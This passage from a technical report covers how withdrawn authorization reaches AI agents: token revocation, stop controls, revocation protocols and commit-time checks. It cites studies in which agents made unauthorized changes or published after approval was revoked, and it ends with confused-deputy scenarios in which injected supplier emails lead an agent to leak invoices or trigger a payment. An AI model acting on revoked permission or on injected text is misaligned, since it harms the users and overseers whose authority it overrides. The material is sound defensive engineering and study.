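When the employee clicks "disconnect", the agent's platform might only delete its own copy of the refresh token. The authorization server would then still have a valid authorization on file, and any other copy of the token might still work. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define a message that the platform can send to prevent this:

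1. The platform sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address, along with its own credentials.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to this platform.
3. The server invalidates the token, and possibly others that came from the same consent.
4. The server confirms. If it replies that it is unavailable, the platform has to assume that the token still exists and can try again later.

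This standard requires authorization servers to let platforms revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that they do the same for access tokens. A server that supports revoking both should cancel the access tokens when it cancels the refresh token. It doesn't have to cancel the refresh token when it cancels an access token, so a platform that revokes only its access token may be able to get a new one immediately.

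The employee can also withdraw access in the mail provider's account settings, without using the agent's platform. The platform then detects the withdrawal when its token stops working.

#### A token revoked at 9:05

Suppose the employee doesn't remember the reminders until Friday morning. The run starts at 9:00 and receives a self-contained access token valid for 60 minutes. A self-contained token includes its expiry time and the authorization server's signature, so the mail service can check it without contacting that server. At 9:05 the employee disconnects the mailbox, and the authorization server revokes the refresh token.

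The run can't get another access token. But the mail service has no reason to reject the one the run already has, which can work until 10:00. The delay is the token's remaining life:

60 minutes − 5 minutes = 55 minutes

An agent can easily send forty emails in that time.

The delay in cutting off access would not have mattered on Thursday. A weekly job with one-hour tokens has a live token for about one hour in 168, so a disconnection at almost any time takes full effect before the next run. A job that runs every half-hour nearly always has a live token, so the delay usually matters. It also matters when someone disconnects because a run is going wrong, since the token is still live then.

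#### Asking the authorization server

The mail service can shorten the delay by checking each token it receives with the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies this exchange, in which the mail service sends the token and the server returns whether it is active. In the example, the server would report the token as inactive from 9:05, and the next email would fail.

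Checking a token with the authorization server adds a call to every request, so a service may reuse an answer for a few minutes. Richer notes that a reused answer is less current. If the mail service had checked at 9:04 and kept the answer for five minutes, the run could send mail until 9:09. The server's response normally doesn't include the reason a token is inactive, so the mail service may be unable to report whether the employee withdrew access or the token expired.

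#### Sending out a signal

A third method is for the sign-in system to notify services when something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight kinds of notice. A "session revoked" notice can identify a session, a user, a device or a whole organization. Another reports a change to a fact recorded in a token, such as the user's role. After Wednesday's transfer, such a notice could give the accounting system the employee's new role without anyone having to remember the scheduled job.

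None of the eight CAEP notices means that a user no longer wants a particular job. CAEP is one of three specifications that the OpenID Foundation approved as final, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*, but products may not support all eight notices. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange them. It covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet company rules, and a product doesn't have to support all three. It doesn't cover changes of role.

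Microsoft has offered a version of this in Entra, its sign-in system, since 2022, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) recounts. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, five events lead services such as Exchange and SharePoint to reject tokens that haven't expired:

- An administrator disables or deletes the account.
- The user's password changes.
- The user gets multifactor authentication.
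- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's software rates the user as high risk.

The rejection is meant to be almost immediate but can take up to 15 minutes. Because the signals now end access without waiting for a token to expire, Microsoft lets access tokens last up to 28 hours in applications that support the feature.

All five events concern the person's whole account. Withdrawing consent from one agent is not among them, so an agent with a 28-hour token could presumably keep its access for more than a day after the employee disconnects it. Changes to a user's groups can also take up to a day to reach the services. If the company made Wednesday's transfer by changing groups, the old rights might still work on Thursday morning. An administrator can speed this up by revoking all the employee's sessions. Guest accounts, which contractors often have, don't get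 the fast response.

Not all Microsoft products support continuous access evaluation. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, added the feature in late 2025. Before then, a disabled user could keep access for up to an hour, according to Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager. Copilot Studio belongs to a group of products called Power Platform, and the Power Platform edition of Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists only one of them, the database Dataverse, as supporting it.

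For the token that the run received at 9:00 on Friday, the methods compare like this:

| How the mail service checks the token | Latest time it could work after revocation at 9:05 |
|---|---|
| It asks the authorization server at every request | 9:05 |
| It asked at 9:04 and reuses answers for five minutes | 9:09 |
| It receives a signal after 15 minutes | 9:20 |
| It checks only the signature and a 60-minute expiry | 10:00 |
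| It checks only the signature and a 28-hour expiry, and no signal arrives | 13:00 on Saturday |

### Stopping a run that has already started

At 9:05 the employee could also open the run and press "stop". *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested what such controls do in six open-source frameworks for building agents. It tested live runs rather than schedules or tokens, but a scheduled agent built on one of these frameworks would use the same controls.

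Khan wrote a small program without a language model for each test. Where a real agent would send an email or make a payment, the program added a line to a log. If a line appeared after the stop, the control had failed. Several of the failures depended on running slow tools on a separate thread, as agents often do so that the rest of the program can continue.

| Framework | Another action runs while one awaits approval | An action takes effect after cancellation | An action takes effect after a time limit | An action repeats when the run resumes |
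|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | No | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before actions | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes, and the error appears only afterwards | No result |
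| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cancelling made the main program stop waiting for the tool, but the thread still finished the action. Khan found the same in Temporal, a system that companies use to keep long jobs running through crashes. A task that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, but an otherwise identical task that never reported back completed its action.

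The damage from a late cancellation is usually limited to the action in progress. If the invoice agent sends its forty reminders one at a time, one more supplier gets an email, but if it passes them all to a single tool, all forty may go out.

The approval failure is more serious because it makes a refusal useless. If a run proposes two actions at once and one of them needs approval, the framework holds that one back but carries out the other while the user is still deciding. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the wait, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

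How often this happens depends on how often a model proposes such a pair. On ten tasks that Khan wrote to make such pairs possible, GPT-4o proposed one in 14% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and DeepSeek V4-flash in none. When models drove real, unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs carried out an action during the pause. On more natural customer-service tasks, though, the models made their changes one at a time, so they never triggered the flaw. Newer models may behave differently.

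Khan also built a gate that sits outside the frameworks, and every action is supposed to pass through it. The gate blocked all the failures the tests had found, but it can't stop an action that reaches a service by another route.

### Work that the run has already handed on

Work may continue even after a user successfully stops a run and its token is revoked. Suppose that by 9:05 the run has queued twenty reminders to suppliers, which a separate mail program will send during the morning. It has also set a timer to chase the same suppliers on Monday and obtained a narrower token for the mail program. The employee then cancels the run, the authorization server revokes the original token, and the process ends. The mail program can still send the twenty reminders, and the timer is still set.

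Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents that give each other tasks, both treat cancellation as a request. A reply that accepts the request doesn't prove that the work has ended. Neither does an empty list of running processes, since a timer needs no running process until it goes off.

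Their protocol withdraws a user's original grant of authority, along with everything that depends on it:

1. A central ledger marks the grant as retired. From then on, nobody can use it to create new tokens, tasks or timers. In the same step, the ledger fixes the list of services involved and of messages already on their way between them.
2. The system finds all the work that is relying on the retired grant, including queued messages, timers and tokens derived from other tokens.
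3. Each service sets up a block, which Zhu and Wang call a fence. After that, the service refuses any action that relies on the retired grant, even if the run scheduled the action earlier.
4. Each service issues a receipt for every relevant action that it accepted before its block was in place.
5. The system matches every message that one service sent to another with a final outcome. The recipient accepted it, refused it, or let it expire.
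6. If everything is accounted for, the system issues a certificate that the old grant can't cause any new action.

The first step alone would not stop the twenty queued reminders, because the mail service doesn't check the ledger for each one. Suppose the ledger retires the grant at 9:05:00 and the mail service's block takes effect at 9:05:20. The service still sends a reminder it accepts at 9:05:10 and issues a receipt for it, but it rejects one that arrives at 9:05:30. The protocol doesn't recall emails, so the certificate means only that no more will be sent.

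Matching sent messages with received ones can catch a reminder in transit that separate checks would miss. The queue could correctly report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a reminder, and the mail program could correctly report that it has received nothing just before that reminder arrives. The protocol therefore gives each message its own identifier and tracks it to an outcome. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out.

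The protocol has three possible results: stopped, not stopped and unknown. Waiting longer never turns "unknown" into "stopped". If a service can't list its pending work or block the old grant, the result is "unknown", and Zhu and Wang prove that no outside observer could reliably do better. This is a large obstacle in practice, because a service such as mail may reject a token but offer no way to list the delayed messages it accepted under that token.

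#### When somebody else has also authorized the work

The employee's successor may also have signed up for the reminders and may want them to continue. If the system removed all the work connected with the employee, it would cancel the successor's reminders too, but if it left the mail program running as before, the program would keep using permission that the employee had withdrawn.

Zhu and Wang have the system record which sets of grants would be enough for each piece of work, and which set it is using. With A for the employee's grant and B for the successor's, there are two different cases:

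- Either grant is enough, written {A}, {B}. When the employee withdraws A, the work can switch to B.
- The work needs both grants, written {A, B}, perhaps because the company requires two people to approve large payments. When the employee withdraws A, the work has to stop.

Switching from grant A to grant B is a new authorization decision. Grant B must be valid at the time of the switch, and the remaining work must be exactly the same as before. The service then replaces A with B in a single step, so the work never runs without a grant or on A while labeled as B. A successor who has only inherited the employee's job title has not given a grant, so the reminders stop until that person agrees to them.

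#### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang ran a version of the protocol on 17 cases. In seven of them, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the attempt to stop it began:

| Attempt to stop the work | Cases | What happened to the scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | The service accepted it both times |
| Retiring the grant, with no block at the service | 1 | The service accepted it |
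| Retiring the grant and blocking it at the service | 2 | The service refused it both times |
| The same, after a restart or from a process with out-of-date records | 2 | The service refused it both times |

The other ten covered cases such as switching to another grant, services that give too little information, and messages still in transit. All 17 ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program agreed with every result and rejected all 44 deliberately altered records.

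These results show whether the program follows its own rules. The services were stand-ins on the same machine, the actions were entries in a file, and no request went to a real mail service, scheduler or OAuth server. The comparison is strong evidence that the block at the service is what stops late actions, because the scheduled action was the same each time. It does not show how many real providers could supply the blocks and receipts that the protocol needs.

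### Remembering who granted what

A system can switch work to another grant only if it has kept a record of the grants. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of current permissions is not enough. In its example, an agent schedules a data export, and the organization then withdraws the authority it gave to that agent's manager. The system has to refuse the export if the agent's permission came only from the manager, but it can go ahead if the organization had also given the agent permission directly. The list of permissions before the withdrawal is the same in both cases, so the system can't use it to tell them apart.

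Choi and colleagues also calculate how many such histories there can be. Take a company owner and ten employees in a chain, where the owner gives access to the first employee, the first gives it to the second, and so on. Anybody in the chain may also have given access directly to someone further down. With N employees there are N(N − 1)/2 possible direct grants of this kind, which for ten employees is

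10 × 9 / 2 = 45

None of these 45 grants changes who has access today, since everybody already has it through the chain, but any of them could determine who keeps access after a revocation. That makes 2⁴⁵ possible histories, about 35 trillion, that result in the same permissions now but can require different decisions later. The system needs only 45 bits to record which history is true, one for each possible grant. It has to record the grants as they are made, because it can't work them out later from the current permissions.

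The designer also has to decide what happens if the manager gets access back. Under one of the rules that Choi and colleagues analyse, the manager's old grants stay on file and become valid again. Under the other, the system deletes them and the manager has to make them again. Deleting them seems safer for scheduled work, because otherwise a forgotten export could resume after months without anyone having reviewed it.

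#### Leaving the record to the model

A developer might let the agent track grants and withdrawals in its own notes. Choi and colleagues tested language models on pairs of histories that had the same current permissions but required opposite answers after the same revocation. A model scored on a pair only if it got both answers right.

Given a short summary of events, three of four open-weight models got none of the 16 pairs right and the fourth got two. When the models also received the correct current decision from a trusted source, their scores rose to 15 or 16. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history and none with the summary. The two summaries in each of those 32 pairs were identical, so no model could have answered both correctly.

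Models also lost information when they kept the record themselves. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right from notes it had updated as events arrived, compared with 94 from an exact record. Gemma 4 got 61 right from its notes and 88 from the exact record. The exact record would have fitted in the space allowed for the notes. An agent that summarizes its own history between weekly runs could make similar mistakes, which is another reason not to rely on telling the agent to stop.

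In a separate test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 trials. All eight took effect when the authorization check was only advisory, but none did when ordinary software enforced it. The model's judgment was no better with enforcement, but the software had the record and could block the actions.

### Whether withdrawal should halt pending work

These methods can stop different amounts of work, so somebody has to decide how much a withdrawal should stop. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economics paper with policy proposals, argues that when a user revokes an agent's access, the agent's active credentials should stop working, its pending automated work should stop, and its provider should delete the user's data or limit how long it keeps the data. The user should also be able to keep the underlying account.

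Zhang and Xu argue that delegation gives an agent no claim to the user's account. The agent has only the user's continuing authorization, so it has no basis to keep working after the user withdraws permission. They add that without effective revocation, delegation would start to resemble handing over the account. They propose that future rules hold the provider responsible if its agent ignores a revocation. They aren't describing existing law, and they don't present these as the only rules their economic model could support.

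Under this rule, disconnecting the mailbox at 9:05 would require the provider to cancel the refresh token, stop the run, empty the queue and remove Monday's timer. That is probably what most people expect when they click "disconnect", and the provider can find the queue and the timer much more easily than the employee can.

The main difficulty is that stopping a run halfway can itself do harm. If the run has made a payment but hasn't yet recorded it in the accounts, an immediate stop leaves the books wrong, and a colleague may pay the same bill again. The provider might need a narrow permission to finish the record, which the user's withdrawal seems to forbid. Other people may also have a claim on the work, like the successor who has separately authorized the reminders.

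A rule would also have to define "pending". Zhu and Wang draw a usable line at the moment when a service accepts an action and will make no further authorization decision about it. By that test, a reminder waiting in the agent's queue is pending, and the provider would have to cancel it. A reminder that the mail service has accepted for delivery is not pending, even if the supplier hasn't received it yet.

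## Checking permission at the moment an action takes effect

Suppose the Friday run starts at 9:00, and the platform confirms that the employee currently has permission to send reminders. The agent then spends four minutes reading the invoice list and writing emails. At 9:03 the head of finance withdraws approval for one reminder because the company is now in a dispute with that supplier, but the agent still sends it at 9:04.

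The 9:00 check was correct when it ran. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something that then changes before the program relies on the answer. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests shortening the gap between the check and the action if a program can't do both in a single step, but warns that this "will not fix the problem".

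Repeating the 9:00 check at 9:04 wouldn't have helped, because the employee still had the general right to send mail. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent in the same situation. The agent keeps its standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000, but its authorization for a particular order goes out of date.

### Flaws in existing products

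OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind in its queue of commands for other machines. According to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.22*, earlier versions did not recheck a queued command against the current policy before delivering it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026) explains that if an administrator shortened the list of allowed commands, a command already in the queue could still go through under the old list. VulnCheck rates the flaw as low severity.

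The problem is older than AI agents. An advisory from Jenkins (2024), which makes software for automated builds, describes a flaw that let users rerun an old build whose script was no longer approved. Never-approved scripts were not affected. The corrected version blocks reruns of builds whose scripts are not approved.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 advisories about flaws already fixed in OpenClaw, Claude Code and the code editor Cursor. In five of them, an approval still applied after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and OpenClaw ran the new version.

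In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, so nothing had to change between the approval and the action. OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw approval meant for a command on one machine could be replayed on another. In Claude Code, a user could approve a plugin at one fixed version and instead get the newest code on a branch with the same name.

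The 17 advisories show that a check has to compare the approval with the action, as well as confirm that the approval is still in force. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are across products.

### The five conditions

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. To commit a change is to make it permanent, as when a mail service accepts a message for delivery or a database saves a new value. At that moment, the action needs a justification that meets five conditions:

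| Condition | What it requires | How a Friday reminder could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval for this exact action is in force | The head of finance withdrew it at 9:03 |
| Current facts | The facts behind the approval still hold | Somebody settled the invoice at 9:02 |
| Completed dependencies | Every step that had to come first is finished | A second reviewer hasn't signed off |
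| Match with the action | The target, operation and content are the approved ones | The email is going to a different address |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the run doing the work | The employee cancelled this run and started another |

With J for a justification, the rule is roughly:

Valid(J) = Live ∧ Current ∧ Ready ∧ Bound ∧ Eligible ∧ Coherent

The symbol ∧ means "and". The first five terms are the conditions in the table, in the same order. "Coherent" means that all the evidence belongs to the same justification. The full formula also requires every necessary piece of evidence to be present and to come from a source trusted for that kind of fact. The action may go ahead if at least one justification is valid:

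Authorized = ∃J Valid(J)

If the employee's approval had lapsed, a separate approval from the successor would therefore be enough. An "always allow" can serve as the live grant each week without a new approval, if the approval system can derive permission for each exact email from what it recorded when the employee clicked it.

### Two approvals for one ticket

The coherence condition prevents a mistake that is easy to make when different systems supply the evidence. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent wants to change the status of ticket 42 in a ticketing system:

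1. Somebody gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7.
2. The ticket changes and is now at version 8.
3. Somebody gives approval 4 for version 8.
4. Somebody revokes approval 4. Approval 3 is still on file.

| | Is the approval in force? | Is it for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

Neither approval permits the change. But a program that checks the conditions separately allows it, because it finds an approval in force (number 3) and evidence of an approval for version 8 (number 4). Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, but no current approval covers the ticket as it now stands.

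The careless program mistakenly lets different justifications meet different conditions, whereas commit-time authorization requires a single justification that meets them all. To enforce this, each piece of evidence carries the identifier of its justification, and the service rejects any mix of evidence from different justifications. If somebody reinstates approval 4, the change can go ahead on approval 4's own evidence.

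Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that the rule prevents this mistake, provided that identifiers are unique, the policy requires a current version, and the systems supplying evidence do not falsify it. None of the 17 advisories involves such a mixture, which appears only in cases built for the study. In one of these cases, a ticket service made the unauthorized change once Santos-Grueiro removed the coherence check.

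### Checking and writing in one step

Even a complete check can go out of date before the write, so the service that makes the change has to do both together:

1. The service locks the records involved.
2. It looks for a complete, current justification.
3. If it finds one, it makes the change. Otherwise it refuses.
4. It releases the lock.

If the head of finance withdraws approval before step 1, the service refuses the write. A withdrawal during step 2 waits for the lock and takes effect after the write, so no withdrawal can take effect between step 1 and the write.

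Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, also checks requests before they reach the service. This early check catches many bad requests and identifies missing evidence, but the decision isn't final until the service repeats the check while holding its lock.

Many web services already have a simpler one-step check. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014), since replaced by a newer standard, lets a client ask a server to make a change only if a condition holds, such as the record still being at the version the client read. This stops one person from overwriting another's edit, but it doesn't detect a revoked approval, because revoking an approval leaves the ticket at version 7.

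A record can also change while the approval to write to it remains valid. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one agent session requested approval to write to a file while a second session saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, its write replaced the newer version, although nobody had revoked anything. In 300 constructed cases, a version check at the moment of writing blocked all 160 conflicting writes and allowed all 140 valid ones.

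A time limit on approvals can't replace this check, as Zhang, Jing and colleagues point out. A short limit rejects approvals from people who take time to review, and a long one leaves time for a quick edit. Choosing a limit is especially hard for scheduled runs. If Friday's run waits until Tuesday for the employee to approve an action, the limit has to be at least four days.

### When another service holds the approvals

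The finance department might keep its approvals in one system and send its email through another. The mail service can't lock the approval system's records, so it needs a short-lived copy of the permission. Santos-Grueiro uses a single-use reservation:

1. The approval system checks the justification for one exact email.
2. It issues a reservation that names the email, the version of the invoice record, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
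3. The mail service checks the reservation, marks the number as used and accepts the email, all in one step.

The drawback is that the reservation survives a withdrawal. If it lasts 10 seconds and the head of finance withdraws approval after three, the email can still go out during the remaining seven. The two services' clocks may also disagree slightly. With τ for the reservation's lifetime and ε for how far each clock can be from the true time, the service can use the reservation no later than

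τ + 2ε

after the approval system issues it. With a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks accurate to a thousandth of a second, that is 10.002 seconds. A self-contained access token leaves the same kind of opening, but it can last an hour.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) rechecks at the moment of the action whether anyone has revoked the original permission, so a revocation takes effect even before a permit expires. But when Santos-Grueiro ran its published code, a permit given for version 7 of a ticket still worked at version 8. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) checks authority three times. If the provider supports it, the last check can be part of the provider's own transaction, which removes the gap between the check and the action.

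Santos-Grueiro compared the reservation with weaker methods in 300 runs, using separate approval and ticket services. A language model prepared each request, and the test then changed the approval while leaving the ticket alone:

| Method | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Change made | Change made |
| Ticket version only | Change made | Change made |
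| The agent's software rechecks both services | Refused | Change made |
| A separate step rechecks both services before the write | Refused | Change made |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

Every method allowed the change when an approval was still valid. The outcomes were the same for all five models tested, because the model did nothing more in the run after preparing the request. In all these runs, the withdrawal came before the approval system issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawal during a reservation's lifetime only with a simulated clock. In that test, the reservation worked until it expired, as the formula predicts.

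### What agents did when permission changed

An agent could avoid some of these problems by checking again before it acts. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on local services. The instructions told each model to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind the approval, still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. There were two such changes per task, making 36 cases for each model, and every case ran in three versions:

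- With no signal, the agent wasn't told about the change.
- With a notice, the agent received a factual message about it.
- With a status tool, the agent could look up the current position at any time.

The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorized change when the service did not check permission.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs that used the status tool after the change |
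|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused many of its runs under a cybersecurity rule, so its results cover only the remaining runs.

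The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice. The status tool helped much less, because most models rarely used it. But GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to two. Qwen did poorly with notices partly because, in 12 of its 15 failures, it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before a notice could arrive.

In 22 of the 36 cases with no signal, none of the agent's tools could reveal the change, so any agent that finished the task had to do so without permission. Those failures are weak evidence about the models. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed the change, but GPT still made 8 unauthorized changes, Sonnet 9 and Gemma 13.

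A Friday run would often be in the "no signal" position, since the head of finance is unlikely to tell an agent that permission has been withdrawn. Giving the run a status tool and telling it to check before every email would probably help a model like GPT-5.6, but permission could still be withdrawn after the last check.

#### Actions that wait for approval

Sometimes the agent has no chance to recheck before an action takes effect. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it. Once the approval arrives, LangChain runs the action without rechecking anything. Santos-Grueiro changed the records or the permission during the pause in 23 runs, and all 28 pending writes went through without authority. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so a more careful model would not have prevented them.

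A scheduled run that waits over a weekend for approval could have the same problem. The employee would see Friday's details on Tuesday and click "allow", and the email would go out about an invoice that somebody settled on Monday.

#### Success without permission

A task's success doesn't show that the agent had permission. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, and revoked it just before the first change. Without protection, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still completed all their runs, and the benchmark's own scoring gave every run full marks because it checks only the final state of the database. A company that only counts the reminders it sends would also miss unauthorized ones.

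### What the service enforced

In the 18-task study, no unauthorized change went through when the service checked permission under its lock. Santos-Grueiro says the design guaranteed this result, because the service and the scoring used the same rule. The more useful results are how many valid actions the service preserved and what the agents did after a refusal.

When nothing had changed, the protected service refused no valid writes. Each model faced 108 protected cases in which something had changed. In 42 of these, the agent had a legitimate way to continue, such as renewing an out-of-date fact, and in the other 66 it had to stop. GPT found a legitimate way to continue in 30 of the 42 cases, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine.

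In another experiment, each model used the coding agent OpenHands to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it. After the agent had read the approval to publish to production, the version that customers use, the release service withdrew that approval. The agent's instructions gave a command for checking the approval's status and named staging, a separately approved place to publish, as the fallback if production approval was lost.

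GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs under each condition, making 12 runs per condition. When the release service checked only that the code repository was unchanged, it allowed all 12 publications whose approval had been withdrawn. When it also checked the approval, it allowed none of those, but still allowed all 12 publications whose approval stayed in force.

None of the three models checked the status before first trying to publish, though their instructions told them how, so the service determined whether the attempt worked. After a refusal, the agent published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so there is little evidence of how they handle a refusal.

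All the code from GPT, Fable and Sonnet passed its tests, including the code they published without permission.

### Added delay and unnecessary refusals

CommitGate adds very little delay. Compared with a simpler authorizer that used the same reservations, it added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the preliminary check, and less than one millisecond to a complete process of about 47 to 57 milliseconds. This is the extra time for CommitGate's more detailed evidence and excludes the time that approvals and reservations take in both systems. Even the complete process would add only about two seconds to a run that sent forty emails one after another.

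Unnecessary refusals could be a bigger problem. When sixteen workers held reservations for the same version of one record, only one in sixteen succeeded, because the first write changed the version and made the other fifteen reservations out of date. The same could happen in the invoice job. If each approval depends on the version of the whole invoice list, and the run marks the list after each reminder, the first reminder would invalidate the other 39 approvals.

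A company can avoid this by making each approval depend only on the facts relevant to it, such as the status of one invoice. In nine of Santos-Grueiro's test cases, something irrelevant changed before the write. Checks limited to the relevant facts allowed all nine actions, while checks on a counter for the whole service refused all nine.

### Facts missing from the policy

The service can't protect a relevant fact that the policy leaves out. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested a similar mechanism on 10,302 proposed actions and made 4,403 of them invalid after the first check. The first check alone necessarily let all 4,403 through, because the changes came later. A final check of only the action let through 60.5% of them, and a final check of only the permissions and surrounding facts let through 39.0%. Checking both blocked all the invalid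 actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

Shu then tried the mechanism on the wider set of attacks that Zheng and Yang had built for CONTINUITY. Of these 2,560 attacks, 25% succeeded, mostly by exploiting facts that Shu's policy didn't cover, such as where data had come from. CONTINUITY stopped all 2,560. Shu's reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's approach let through 44.5%, though Santos-Grueiro points out that it used a different policy and service.

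The service must also support the check, and an ordinary mail provider has no record of what the head of finance approved. A company could put its own mail gateway in front of the provider and have the gateway make the check, but this works only if the agent has no other way to send mail. If the approval system is down, the gateway has to hold or refuse the reminders.

Commit-time authorization can't undo earlier actions either. If the run had sent twenty reminders by 9:03, the suppliers already have them. Information the agent has already read or passed on stays disclosed, even if the service refuses its later requests.

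The forgotten job's reminders pass by default, because nobody withdrew approval after Wednesday's transfer and the employee's "always allow" still counts as a valid grant. If the company added a condition that the employee must still work in finance, and the personnel system supplied that fact, the first reminder on Friday would fail.

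## How a scheduled run becomes a confused deputy

A run can pass every check on the employee's permission and still act for someone else. Suppose a supplier answers last week's reminder on Thursday and asks for the full list of unpaid invoices, supposedly to reconcile its records. When the run reads the message on Friday, the employee's approval allows it to open the list and send mail. If it attaches the list to its reply, the supplier can see every other supplier's unpaid invoices, and the run has become a confused deputy because it used the employee's authority for the supplier.

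### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem and described an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into working programs, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

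The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler's licence covered SYSX, and the write destroyed the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to put debugging output in SYSX, but some users might have a right to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was originally correct, but it became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence.

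The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to go through, so nobody chooses a key. To open a file, for example, a Unix program supplies the file's name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

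In many scheduled runs, the agent chooses a recipient and writes a message, and the platform attaches the employee's token. The mail service receives the same token whether the message was prompted by the employee's instruction or by a supplier's reply.

### Authority from Monday, text from Thursday

In Hardy's case, a single command combined the licence with the user's request. In the invoice job, the employee grants the authority on Monday, the supplier provides the text on Thursday, and the run combines them on Friday. Gallo (2026) points out in *Proof-of-Continuity* that the program that will use the authority may not exist yet when somebody grants it, so the grant can't always be tied to that program in advance.

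By Gallo's definition, the run is a confused deputy if four things are true:

- The supplier has no right to send out the invoice list.
- The run has that right.
- The supplier sends the run a request.
- The run sends out the list because of the request.

Gallo writes each action as (*o*, *r*, *ℓ*), where *o* is the operation, *r* is the thing it applies to, and *ℓ* is the chain of events that caused it. A proper reminder and the message with the list attached might then be:

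(send, mail, employee's instruction)

(send, mail, supplier's reply)

A check that considers only the token's permissions ignores *ℓ*, so it treats both actions as (send, mail) and must allow both or refuse both. Gallo proves that any rule that separates them must use some information about *ℓ*. Binding the token to the platform's key doesn't supply that information, because it only identifies the holder.

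Agents also differ from Hardy's compiler in how they decide. Surapani and colleagues note that a language model's choices depend on the text it is given and involve chance, and that the harmful request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent but leaves out the user's restriction to reading. The payment service confirms that the caller's credential is valid and pays. It can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

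### A shared agent on its maker's account

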